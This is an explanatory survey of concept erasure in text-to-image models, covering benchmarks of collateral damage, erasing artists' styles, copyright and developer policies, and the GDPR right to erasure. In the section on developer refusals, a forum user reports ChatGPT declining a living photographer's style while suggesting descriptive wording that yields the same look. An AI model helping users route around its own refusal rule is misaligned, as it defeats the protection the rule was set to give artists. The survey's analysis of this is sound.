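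Animals that a model can still draw after an erasure often look worse than before. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 for the three methods they scored. They also showed 11 people pairs of pictures of concepts that the erasure should have left intact, one from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. The participants generally preferred the original model's pictures and saw fewer distortions in them.

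### A hierarchy of everyday objects

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more systematic test, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). It starts with 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture. A prompt can give an object one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave any of these out. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

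The prompts form a tree that determines what erasing a concept should remove. Erasing "car" should remove every kind of car and nothing else. Erasing "red car" should remove red cars of any size or material but leave red buses. Saha and colleagues applied six methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures per prompt. The table gives CLIP's percentages, and three other recognition models produced similar ones.

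| Method | Target content still drawn | Other content still drawn | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Even the most thorough method, RECE, left the target in almost a quarter of the pictures. UCE preserved the most but still lost more than a quarter of the other content that the original model could draw. SPM removed the least and preserved the least, so a method that removes less doesn't necessarily preserve more.

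These losses are much larger than EraseBench's results for distant concepts would suggest, where houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100%. SEE's detailed prompts may expose damage that a simple prompt for a house misses. The difficulty of the detailed prompts can't fully explain the losses, because the original model handled 92% of those prompts.

The last column measures attribute leakage, in which a property moves from the erased object to another one. For example, after "bench" is erased, the prompt "an image of a wooden bench and a bird" can produce a wooden bird, because "wooden" no longer has a bench to describe. Attention maps showed the word acting on the part of the picture that contained the bird. The original model already made this kind of mistake in 35% of pictures, and the edited models made it in 52% to 61%. The edited models can still draw birds, so a test that only checks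 for the presence of a bird would miss the error.

Erasing a broad category had surprisingly little effect on its members. Saha and colleagues erased the name of each category and then prompted the model for its members, with and without attributes. After they erased "vehicle", CLIP still detected vehicles in 92% to 95% of the resulting pictures, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80% with all six erasure methods.

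The largest drops were for "kitchen", to between 59% and 66%, and "indoor", to between 57% and 62%. These names describe places more than kinds of object. CLIP was used to check whether a picture fitted the group's name, so part of the drop may come from pictures in which the model still generated a fork, but without a kitchen around it.

### Pikachu and the banana

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, chose each target's neighbours automatically, which avoids a person's tendency to list obvious ones. Their 33 targets are ten fictional characters, ten celebrities, ten artists' styles and three kinds of unsafe content. For each target, they used CLIP to find the 100 closest words in WordNet, a large database of English words. They then generated ten pictures of each word with edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

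One of the words tested for Pikachu, the yellow *Pokémon* character, was "banana". The original model produced a recognisable banana in eight pictures out of ten. After Pikachu was erased, the count fell to six with UCE, two with ESD and one with Receler. With MACE, some bananas were the wrong colour, which suggests that erasing Pikachu had affected yellow itself. A difference of one or two pictures in ten means little, but a fall from eight to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

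Named characters were much easier to erase without damaging neighbouring concepts than broad categories. UCE cut the average share of pictures showing the target character from 68% to 3%, while the share of recognisable pictures for neighbouring words fell only from 58% to 50%. For unsafe content, UCE cut the target share only from 65% to 60%. ESD cut it to 34%, but the share of recognisable pictures for neighbouring words fell from 61% to 12%. Moon and colleagues suspect that unsafe content is harder to erase because so many different words can produce it.

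They also translated prompts into five European languages. After concept ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, celebrities still appeared in 2% of pictures from English prompts and 13% from translated ones.

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve methods and nine measures in one software library to make comparisons across papers easier. In its public ranking, which covers the erasure of nudity, no method came first on every measure, and there were large trade-offs between removing the target and preserving image quality.

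The main results of all three benchmarks come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. The percentages may be quite different for newer generators, especially those with text encoders that represent long descriptions better.

### Why the errors run both ways

A simplified version of UCE's calculation shows how a single edit can spare a kitten and damage a lynx. The text encoder represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a matrix W converts that vector into a signal for the image network. Let c be the vector for "cat" and v the signal that "cat" should produce after the edit. The smallest change to W that achieves this gives

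W′ = W + (v − Wc)cᵀ / ‖c‖².

For another word with the vector e, the new signal is

W′e = We + k(v − Wc), where k = (c · e) / ‖c‖².

For "cat" itself, k is 1, so the signal changes completely. If all the vectors have the same length, k is the cosine similarity between the two words, a standard measure of how close their vectors are. Suppose k is 0.7 for both "kitten" and "lynx" (an invented figure). Each word's signal then receives 70% of the change made to "cat". The calculation doesn't take into account that a kitten is a cat in the intended sense and a lynx is not. The full method lets the developer list words whose signals should stay the same, but someone has to think of those words first.

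SEE's results are consistent with this. Saha and colleagues found that erasure worked best on prompts closest to the target and weakened with distance. Among the prompts that erasure should have left unaffected, those closest to the target were also damaged most. The models still drew a red bird after "bird" was erased, and they could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

Two concepts can be close because they look alike, as Pikachu and a banana do, or because their names often occur together. A key looks little like a lock, but captions often mention both. When Amara and colleagues erased "lock" with Receler, the share of recognisable keys fell from 98% to 30%.

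Another problem is that erasing a broad concept can leave the narrower concepts within it. People expect an erasure of vehicles to include cars, but an image model learns from captions, and the caption for a picture of a car is more likely to contain "car" than "vehicle". The model can therefore learn to draw cars without relying on the broader word, and changing its response to "vehicle" leaves most of that ability in place.

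Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, tested whether a concept's similarity to the erased one predicts how much it is damaged, which would let a developer predict damage without generating any pictures. They erased each of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes separately, with three methods, and measured the effect on the other 99 members of the group. They compared four measures of similarity with five measures of damage. No measure of similarity predicted damage well across all groups and methods, and even one of the clearer relationships had a correlation of only −0.28.

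Similarity was more useful for finding the worst-affected neighbours. With one method, SPARE, the scene most similar to the target was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. When Benitez Pereira and colleagues replaced an indoor ice rink with the moon, the most damaged scenes were a hockey arena, a ski slope, a wrestling ring, a velodrome and a boxing ring.

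Predictions were weaker for people and dog breeds. For people and scenes, the researchers also mistakenly compared pictures that started from different random noise. This made the measurements less precise and may have hidden part of the relationship. Similarity can still help a developer decide which concepts to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Listing more of what should go and stay

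One response to incomplete erasure is to erase variants of the concept as well. Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and all 63 of its variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one after another removed couches more effectively than erasing them all at once, although with two erasure methods the model still produced couch-like objects. They judged effectiveness by how often the target appeared, which doesn't measure damage to other concepts, and making so many separate edits may increase that damage.

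Erasing related targets together can, however, improve the pictures the model makes afterward. Amara and colleagues found that the average score for freedom from visible flaws was 72 when they erased a single animal, 78 when they also erased its synonyms and subtypes, and 71 when they added unrelated targets instead.

The other response is to put vulnerable neighbours in the retain set. For "cat", Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and similar animals one by one. The pictures of these animals improved but didn't regain their original quality, and the model gradually began generating cats again. Cats and tigers share much of what distinguishes a cat from a house, so protecting tigers may also protect part of the cat. Retaining unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, did not prevent the flaws.

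A small experiment by Benitez Pereira and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They used SPARE to replace "football field" with the moon and varied the scenes in the retain set. The table shows the change in CLIP's score for how well the pictures matched their prompts. A more negative number means greater damage.

| Scene | Default retain set | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
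| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Erasure with the default retain set damaged the basketball court more than the football field it was meant to remove. Retaining only sports scenes protected both courts almost completely, and the football field disappeared more thoroughly. This experiment involved one target and one method, so it doesn't contradict the result for cats. A football field may be easier to separate from a basketball court than a cat is from a tiger. Both experiments suggest that a retain set protects little unless it contains close neighbours of the target.

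### Drawing the boundary from siblings

Recent methods try to find those neighbours automatically. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first compared anchor concepts by erasing ten targets with several kinds of anchor and keeping everything else the same. Anchors that overlapped with the target left too much of it behind, while unrelated anchors removed it well but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was usually a "sibling", a concept in the same broader category that lacks the target's defining features. For a corgi, this could be another breed of dog.

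SELECT starts with a list of siblings from a language model and discards those strongly associated with the same words as the target. For "blood", these words include "red", "wound" and "stain", and an anchor that evokes them could make blood reappear in generated images. SELECT then substitutes each remaining sibling into prompts written for the target and measures how natural the sentences are. The sibling that fits best becomes the anchor, and the next best go into the retain set.

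Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine targets, including "cat", "banana" and "Spider-Man", with an editing method called SPEED. With a generic anchor such as "sky", the target still appeared in 36% of pictures and its synonyms or variants in 44%. SELECT reduced these figures to 0.5% and 8%, while accuracy on neighbouring concepts rose from 91.6% to 92.5%. But when they erased celebrities with MACE, the generic anchor "a person" balanced removal and preservation slightly better than SELECT did.

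The object results are impressive, but a language model also chose the neighbours for the test. If it omits a vulnerable concept from the siblings, it may well omit the same concept from the test cases. A banana shares Pikachu's colour, for example, but nobody would call it a sibling of Pikachu. Zhang and colleagues also tested eight random concepts for each target, which can reveal general damage but will rarely include a specific match like this one.

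### Drawing the boundary from a graph

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, use a graph of words instead. The program connects two words if the similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold, which is higher in crowded parts of the vocabulary. It then gives the target a score of 1 and lets the score spread through the connections:

s = exp(−φL)y.

Here y contains 1 for the target and 0 for every other word, L is a matrix that describes the connections, and φ (phi) controls how far the score spreads. s contains a score for every word within two connections of the target. The eight highest-scoring words form the cluster to remove. Because scores can spread through intermediate words, the cluster can include a word with no direct connection to the target.

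When a user enters a prompt, the program deletes the words most strongly associated with the cluster and passes the rest to the image model. This takes no training, so a developer can add a new target immediately. The method only suppresses the target, because the image model itself doesn't change.

The graph lets people inspect the cluster before using it, but Han and colleagues set the cluster's size at eight words for every target. There are far more than eight kinds of vehicle, while a minor cartoon character may not have eight words that belong to it, in which case the program would fill the rest of the cluster with neighbours.

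### The benchmark's list is also a judgement

In Han and colleagues' example, the cluster for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda". EraseBench also treats grizzlies as part of the target, along with polar bears, but it lists pandas among the animals that should survive. GrOCE would therefore score lower on EraseBench for removing pandas. Giant pandas do belong to the bear family, but a toy company might want a model that can still generate pandas after bears are removed.

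Amara and colleagues used a language model to propose many of these lists. People then checked the concepts, partly to make sure the image model could draw them. Some of the choices are debatable. Under these lists, a model that has unlearned "gun" should still draw a "weapon", and one that has unlearned "protest" should still draw a "riot". After nudity is removed, the model should still draw the Venus de Milo, a half-naked statue. A museum would probably want that, but a company making software for young children might not.

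Automatic selection doesn't avoid the problem. Moon and colleagues treat all 100 of CLIP's closest words as content to preserve, whatever the reason for the request. They also excluded everyday objects from their targets because they thought requests to remove something as general as a car were unrealistic. SEE consists entirely of such objects, so the two benchmarks partly measure different tasks.

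Moving a few animals between the list to keep and the list to erase can reverse a ranking of methods. If lynxes and tigers should be kept, Receler's results for "cat" look destructive. If a client wanted the whole cat family gone, the same results would be close to a success. Its worst failure in the table would be tigers, which still appear in 27% of pictures, compared with 90% for UCE.

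## Where does an artistic style begin and end?

People may disagree about whether a panda is a bear, but they can agree on which animal they are discussing. An artist's style is harder to define because it consists of ways of painting, many of which other artists also use. A request to remove Van Gogh's style from an image model could mean at least four things.

| What the request could mean | What should stop | What could remain |
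|---|---|---|
| His name as a prompt | "A harbour by Van Gogh" producing his look | The same look from a description of his brushwork |
| Particular works | Copies of *The Starry Night* | New night skies in his manner |
| Recurring subjects | Paintings of sunflowers, cypresses and wheat fields | A bus painted in his manner |
| Manner of execution | Thick, curving strokes of bright colour | Sunflowers painted in another manner |

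Tests of style erasure often mix these meanings. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses ChatGPT's descriptions to build a list of labels for each artist. Van Gogh's list includes a broad manner ("post-impressionist art"), two subjects ("sunflower painting" and "cypress trees") and a specific work ("Starry Night scene"), and the paper treats them all as characteristic of his style. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists ten artists whose styles Stable Diffusion reproduces well, but one of them, *Ajin: Demi-Human*, is a manga series.

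Many studies also let a general-purpose AI model decide what counts as the presence of a style. *SHIFT* (2026), for example, asks GPT-4o whether a picture is in a given artist's style and allows only "yes" or "no". For Van Gogh, a "yes" could be based on the brushwork or on the sunflowers.

A method can also weaken the association between a picture and an artist's name without changing the picture's style. *EGLOCE* (2026) steers pictures away from whatever CLIP associates with the name, and reports only limited gains for artists' styles. CLIP responds mainly to what a picture shows and largely misses fine texture, so its score for how well a picture matches the name can fall while a person sees no difference.

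### Recognising an artist from a set of works

In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 of Van Gogh's works by title. Very few of the results were close copies, but most showed his style, so a search for copied images would have missed what the model had learned. The researchers therefore define a style as a set of elements that recur across an artist's work. They conclude that an artist has a distinctive style if a classifier can consistently tell that artist's works from everyone else's.

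Their tool, ArtSavant, starts with about 91,000 paintings from the online collection WikiArt by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works. CLIP turns each painting into a list of numbers, and a small network learns from 80% of the paintings to predict the artist from these numbers. On the remaining 20%, it identified the right artist 72.8% of the time. ArtSavant then counts an artist as recognised if the network correctly assigns at least half of that artist's remaining works. By this rule, it recognised 89.3% of the artists.

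The network's output includes no explanation, so a second part of ArtSavant describes style in words. It tags each painting from a list of 260 terms for features such as colour, brushwork and subject, then looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work and are rare elsewhere. For example, only Canaletto's work had the combination "repetitive composition, buildings, dark brown colors". This part is less accurate than the network, and its top-ranked artist is correct in 61.6% of cases. When three people judged whether a tag fitted a painting, all three gave the same answer only 51% of the time.

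The network failed to recognise 10.7% of the artists, most of whom fell just short of the halfway mark. Some, such as the Venetian painter Palma il Giovane, worked in a manner common to their period. Jamie Wyeth's paintings were too similar to those of his father, Andrew. Under this definition, such artists have no style of their own for a model to copy, although they could still object to people using their names as prompts.

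Moayeri and colleagues then tested three image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 and OpenJourney, with prompts that named a work and its artist. On average, the network recognised the intended artist for only 20.2% of the 372 artists. For 16 artists, it assigned at least three quarters of the generated pictures to the right name. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

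The low overall figure fits Verma and colleagues' finding that a model needs a few hundred pictures of an artist's work before it can imitate the style. The figure is weak evidence about current generators, which are much more capable, or about models trained further on one artist's work. Moayeri and colleagues did not test such further training, which they consider a greater threat.

### Closer than any other artist

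Human artists imitate each other too, so Moayeri and colleagues added a stricter test, "unprecedented similarity". Let A be an artist's real works, A′ the pictures generated in that artist's name and B the works of any other artist. The test requires

sim(A, A′) ≥ sim(A, B) for every B,

where sim is the share of the second set that the network assigns to the first artist. To measure sim(A, B), they found the artist whose works the network most often mistook for A's, removed that artist from the training data and retrained the network on the other 371. They then checked how many of the removed artist's works it assigned to A.

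In the results shown for OpenJourney, only three of the removed artists had at least half of their works assigned to someone else in this way. Whenever the generated pictures passed the original halfway mark, they also passed the stricter test. The other two generators gave consistent results. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the prompts told the generator to imitate A, while most of the human artists were presumably not trying to.

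The prompts also included the titles of real works, so a generator asked for "the water lilies by Claude Monet" would reproduce Monet's subject as well as his way of painting. ArtSavant's descriptions also mix the two. It matched generated pictures to the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael partly because they contained boats. To test only an artist's way of painting, the prompts would need to ask for subjects the artist never painted.

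The result also depends on which other artists the collection includes. Moayeri and colleagues warn that if it contains only one artist from a broad tradition, the classifier will overestimate how distinctive that artist is. With a single Japanese printmaker in the collection, for example, features of the whole tradition could look like that printmaker's personal style. A classifier can show that an artist is recognisable among a particular set of others, but not which of the recognisable features are the artist's own.

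### What Van Gogh shares with the Impressionists

Moayeri and colleagues describe Van Gogh's style as wavy lines, bright unblended colours and choppy, textured brushwork. Visible strokes and unblended colour were already central to Impressionism, and Van Gogh adopted both after seeing Impressionist work in Paris. The long, swirling strokes are more his own. A model that unlearned all of these features would also become worse at imitating Monet. Han and colleagues state that attempts to erase Van Gogh tend to damage the concepts "impressionism" and "brushstroke", although they don't measure this.

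*Style or Signature?* (Ashton, 2026) tested how far movements have a common look that doesn't depend on recognising individual painters. It used 320 paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten paintings per artist. A program labelled each painting with the most common movement among the five paintings that CLIP found most similar. In a second round, the program excluded other works by the same artist from the comparison.

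| Movement | Correct movement, all works available | Correct movement, artist's other works excluded | Correct artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 94% | 90% | 40% |
| Cubism | 85% | 80% | 24% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 98% | 85% | 71% |
| Surrealism | 71% | 51% | 51% |

The program could still easily recognise Impressionist paintings as Impressionist without the artist's other works, so the movement's members share a look. Surrealism depended much more on individual artists. The program recognised Joan Miró's paintings as his half the time, but without his other works it identified only one in ten as Surrealist. In Abstract Expressionism, a strong personal manner existed alongside a common look.

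Because of these differences, erasing Miró's manner might have little effect on other Surrealists, while erasing Monet's would probably affect the other Impressionists. The sample is small, however, and doesn't include Van Gogh. Ashton points out that the movements differ in subject as well as manner, since Impressionists painted many landscapes and Cubists many still lifes.

Results from an erasure method called CARE give a rough check. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports how much pictures in other artists' styles changed after CARE erased Van Gogh, Picasso or Monet. The figures are FID scores, where lower means less change. They are best compared down each column, because some artists' pictures change more than others no matter which artist is erased.

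| Erased artist | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Caravaggio | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | – | 2.44 | 5.86 | 4.80 | 8.59 |
| Picasso | 5.18 | 1.69 | – | 4.36 | 7.53 |
| Monet | 5.85 | – | 5.46 | 4.22 | 7.21 |

Erasing Van Gogh changed pictures in Monet's style 44% more than erasing Picasso did. The difference was only 10% for Caravaggio's style and 14% for Warhol's. Pictures in Van Gogh's style also changed more when CARE erased Monet than when it erased Picasso. These results are consistent with an effect of technique shared by Monet and Van Gogh, but three erasures are too few to establish it.

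### Separating a manner from a subject

A style affects a whole picture, as *Obliviate* (2026) points out, while an object usually occupies one part of it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, asked whether this difference makes styles harder to erase. They took models with a concept already erased and copied their 16 cross-attention layers, one at a time, into the original model to measure how much each layer contributed to the erasure. They did this for more than 70 artists' styles, 70 objects and 70 celebrities.

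The most important layer accounted for 21% of the total effect for styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that styles are spread more widely through the model than objects are. The lower figure for styles supports this, but styles and objects are much closer to each other than either is to celebrities.

They also measured the damage to 24 other concepts, eight close to the target, eight distant and eight in between. For objects, 39% of the damage fell on the close group and 29% on the distant group. For styles, the damage was spread almost evenly, with 35% on the close group and 33% on the distant group. A retain set of similar artists would therefore miss much of what erasing a style harms.

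Artists' styles lie close together in the model's representation of text, and many unrelated prompts are weakly similar to any given style. *SHIFT* therefore ignores prompts whose similarity to the target is below 0.2 and limits how strongly it steers the rest. This cut-off becomes part of the query scope, because it determines how closely a prompt must resemble Van Gogh's style to trigger the erasure.

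Zhang and colleagues' own method, CAPE, suppresses a style while the model generates a picture and leaves the parameters unchanged. It compares three prompts, such as a church in Van Gogh's style, a harbour in Van Gogh's style and a church in another artist's style. Features common to the first two should reflect the style, and features common to the two churches should reflect the subject. In simplified form, CAPE gives each pattern of features u the score

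S(u) / (V(u) + λC(u)).

S(u) measures how strongly the two Van Gogh pictures share the pattern, C(u) measures how strongly the two churches share it, and V(u) measures how much it varies within the first picture. The weight λ is 0.2 in the experiments. CAPE keeps the 15 patterns with the highest scores and weakens them during generation, most where they are strongest, so a swirling sky changes more than a plain wall.

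In tests on seven artists' styles, CAPE changed textures more than seven other methods did, and CLIP still recognised 97.5% of the objects in the prompts. MACE kept 97.3% of the objects and lowered CLIP's score for the artist's style more than CAPE did. CAPE therefore did better if the request was to remove the artist's manner of execution, and MACE did better if it was to weaken what CLIP associates with the artist. Deleting the artist's name from the prompt failed when the prompt described Van Gogh's brushwork or disguised the spelling of his name.

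CAPE separates style from subject, but it has no explicit step for separating one painter's manner from a movement's. The choice of comparison artist could partly separate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that visible brushwork has S = 0.8 and V = 1. If the second church is by Caravaggio, who shares none of it, C is 0 and the score is 0.80. If it is by Monet, C might be 0.8, and the score falls to 0.69. The brushwork then looks less specific to Van Gogh, but with λ at 0.2 it might still be among the 15 patterns that CAPE suppresses. Someone who wanted to protect impressionism would choose Monet and probably raise λ.

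### Styles with known boundaries

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) avoided these uncertainties in *UNLEARNCANVAS* by applying the styles themselves. They collected 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used the photo-editing service Fotor to convert each one into 60 preset styles. This gave them 24,000 pictures, each with a known style and object.

To test an unlearning method, they train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and then use the method to remove one style. A classifier checks whether the style is gone, whether the other 59 remain and whether the model can still draw all 20 objects. Because every object appears in every style, the test can show whether removing a style has damaged the model's ability to draw, for example, dogs.

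The main advantage of UnlearnCanvas is that its styles can be detected reliably. A classifier identified the style of 98% of the pictures generated by a model trained on UnlearnCanvas, but only 56.7% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained on WikiArt, so a researcher using WikiArt could easily mistake a classifier's error for successful unlearning.

This reliability comes from defining a style as a photo filter. A filter changes every photograph in much the same way, while Picasso's Blue Period looks very different from his Cubist work. A filter also isn't tied to particular subjects, and nobody has to decide which of its features came from an earlier filter. UnlearnCanvas can therefore show that a method removes a consistent surface treatment and spares others, but not whether the method would set a sensible boundary between Van Gogh's style and Monet's.

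### What the law protects

United States copyright law does not protect style as a separate element of a work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), copyright covers particular expression but not ideas or methods, and the elements of a style are usually hard to define apart from a particular work. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same rule. Copying a style without copying protected expression is not infringement, even if the style is distinctive and commercially valuable.

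ArtSavant fits poorly with this rule, although Moayeri and colleagues hope that artists will be able to use it in court. It defines a style as something people can identify only by looking at several works together. In comments to the Copyright Office, the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and others argued that a style of that kind is far too abstract for copyright. The Office also cites Benjamin Sobel, who disagrees. He argues that the law sometimes already protects some of what people call style, and that courts regularly recognise interests that span several works.

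Copyright may apply when a request for an artist's style produces a picture that copies protected parts of a particular work. The Copyright Office says that training a model on an artist's works to imitate their style may also support an infringement claim in some situations. Federal unfair competition law can apply when someone passes off an imitation as the artist's own work. State laws on the right of publicity let people control commercial uses of their identity. These laws may protect a style closely associated with a performer, but courts have disagreed. One federal appeals court treated an athlete's style of play as part of his likeness under California law, while a federal court in New York held that New York's statute did not cover a style of performance.

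The Office concluded in July 2024 that these protections might be enough. It recommended leaving style out of a proposed federal law on digital replicas, but said it might reconsider if the protections proved inadequate. Of the four meanings of a style request, the law protects particular works most clearly, offers some protection against misuse of a name, and gives very little to recurring subjects or a manner of execution.

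### What developers refuse

Developers can refuse more than the law requires. OpenAI designed its 2023 image generator, DALL·E 3, to decline requests for images in the style of a living artist. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a more capable generator and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, described a similar refusal.

ChatGPT users were turning their photographs into pictures that resembled the films of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". The Decoder found that ChatGPT refused some Ghibli requests and accepted others. The distinction between an artist's style and a studio's is hard to apply to Ghibli because people closely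 associate its look with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive at the time.

The rule seems to have mainly blocked names. In the forum thread *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user quotes ChatGPT's refusal to make a picture in the style of the living photographer Alex Webb. ChatGPT suggested describing the look in adjectives and photographic terms instead, and offered a prompt with golden-orange sunlight and a dusty haze. The user could still request the style that the refusal was supposed to protect.

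It is unclear whether OpenAI still applies the rule. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describe filters for prompts and finished pictures, but neither mentions artists' styles. The later card gives results for categories such as violence and sexual content.

Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, is stricter about wording. It bars contributors of AI-generated content from using artists' names, the titles of creative works or phrases such as "in the style of" in prompts, titles and keywords. The policy covers what contributors may submit, so it doesn't limit what an image model can draw. Its ban on names has no exception for dead artists, while OpenAI's rule would have allowed Van Gogh, the artist researchers most often use to test style erasure.

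### Protecting a style or leaving it free

The main argument for protecting an artist's style is that generators can imitate it quickly and at scale. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes that a signature style can take years to develop. Human imitators also need time and skill, which used to limit the harm they could do, but a generator can produce any number of imitations for anyone who types the artist's name. One artist told the Copyright Office that in November 2023, the top Google result for the painter Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. The harm went beyond lost sales, because people looking for McKernan's work found an imitation first. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) argues that living artists will bear most of this harm, because a clear and unusual style is the kind worth imitating.

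The case against letting anyone own a style is that artists learn from each other. Maurice de Vlaminck, one of the painters whose styles CAPE suppresses, borrowed heavily from Van Gogh in his early work. If Van Gogh's heirs had owned his style, Vlaminck might have needed their permission. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that restrictions on style would hold back later creators. Google has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Ownership of style could also benefit the people artists are worried about, because someone with a generator could produce new styles much faster than a painter could. *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) already proposes criteria for deciding whether AI-generated art has a unique style that deserves copyright.

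These arguments conflict less if the four meanings stay separate. The objection about shared technique is a strong reason not to remove a manner of execution, especially an Impressionist's, but a weak reason not to block a living artist's name, because painters can learn from Kelly McKernan's work without a model that responds to the name. Blocking the name would also address part of the harm to McKernan by making imitations harder to request and less likely to circulate under that name. It would not stop a user who can describe the paintings well, and to prevent that, a developer would have to decide which colours and brushstrokes belong to McKernan.

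## What would it take to forget a real person?

If a developer stops a model from imitating an artist's work, the model may still be able to produce her face, her voice or facts about her life. When someone asks a developer to "forget me", they could mean at least four things.

Suppose that Hanna Lind, a fictional nurse in Sweden, appears in 40 photographs on the web, most of them taken by her running club. She has multiple sclerosis (MS), which she has discussed only on a patients' forum, under the name Wren.

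| What Hanna may want | What has to change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of her data | The training data and its influence on the model | Compare the model with one retrained without her data |
| No depictions of her | Pictures of her face and recordings of her voice | Run a face or voice recogniser on the outputs |
| Silence about private facts | Answers that connect her with those facts | Ask for the facts in many different ways |
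| No inferences about her | Guesses based on other people's data | Supply harmless details about her and ask for a guess |

A developer can achieve any one of these without the others. If the developer deletes all 40 photographs and retrains an image model, a user can still upload a new photograph and ask for a picture of Hanna in another setting. If the developer blocks her face instead, the model keeps whatever it learned from photographs she never agreed to share. Tests can also cover less than the request. The CelebA-HQ experiment, for example, tested whether a model could restore a deleted photograph, not whether it could draw the same person.

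Feng and colleagues call a person an "identity-level" target, which a prompt can reach through a name, alias, description, face or voice. They treat a link between two things as a separate kind of target, because the developer has to remove the link but keep both things. Hanna's diagnosis is such a link. The model should still be able to explain MS, and perhaps to report her marathon time.

For requests that combine several targets, Feng and colleagues suggest scoring either the worst result or a weighted average. In an invented example, an edited model shows Hanna's face in 1% of tests, imitates her voice in 2% and reveals her diagnosis in 30%. The average is 11%, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 15%, even though her diagnosis is what she most wants to hide. The worst result is the safer measure here because, at 30%, the model would fail.

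### What the right to erasure covers

In the European Union, Hanna's request would probably rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article is in *CHAPTER III* of the regulation, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes online. It entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies:

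- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.
- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

Withdrawing consent will rarely help with data scraped from the web, because the developer probably never asked for consent. Private developers often rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets them use data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh theirs. Hanna would have to object on grounds relating to her own situation, or argue that the developer broke the law. If she objects, the developer must stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

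Article 17 also has exceptions that let an organisation keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It may also keep data for archives, research and statistics, but only if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend this by two months for complex requests. That is enough time to erase someone from a customer database, but hardly enough to retrain a large model after every request.

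Even ordinary deletion often goes wrong. The European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together to keep their application of the GDPR consistent, reported that these regulators had questioned 764 organisations about erasure and found seven recurring problems (EDPB, 2026). Some organisations used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data, and CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure* adds that some had difficulty deleting data from backups.

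### Does the right reach the model?

Article 17 covers the photographs in a developer's dataset, but it is still disputed whether it also covers a model's parameters. Bogen and colleagues argue that requiring a developer to delete a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the article, since the model was also trained on data from thousands of other people.

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data, a question on which national regulators had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, whether someone extracts the data deliberately or gets it by accident from an ordinary prompt.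 The assessment must cover every means someone is reasonably likely to use.

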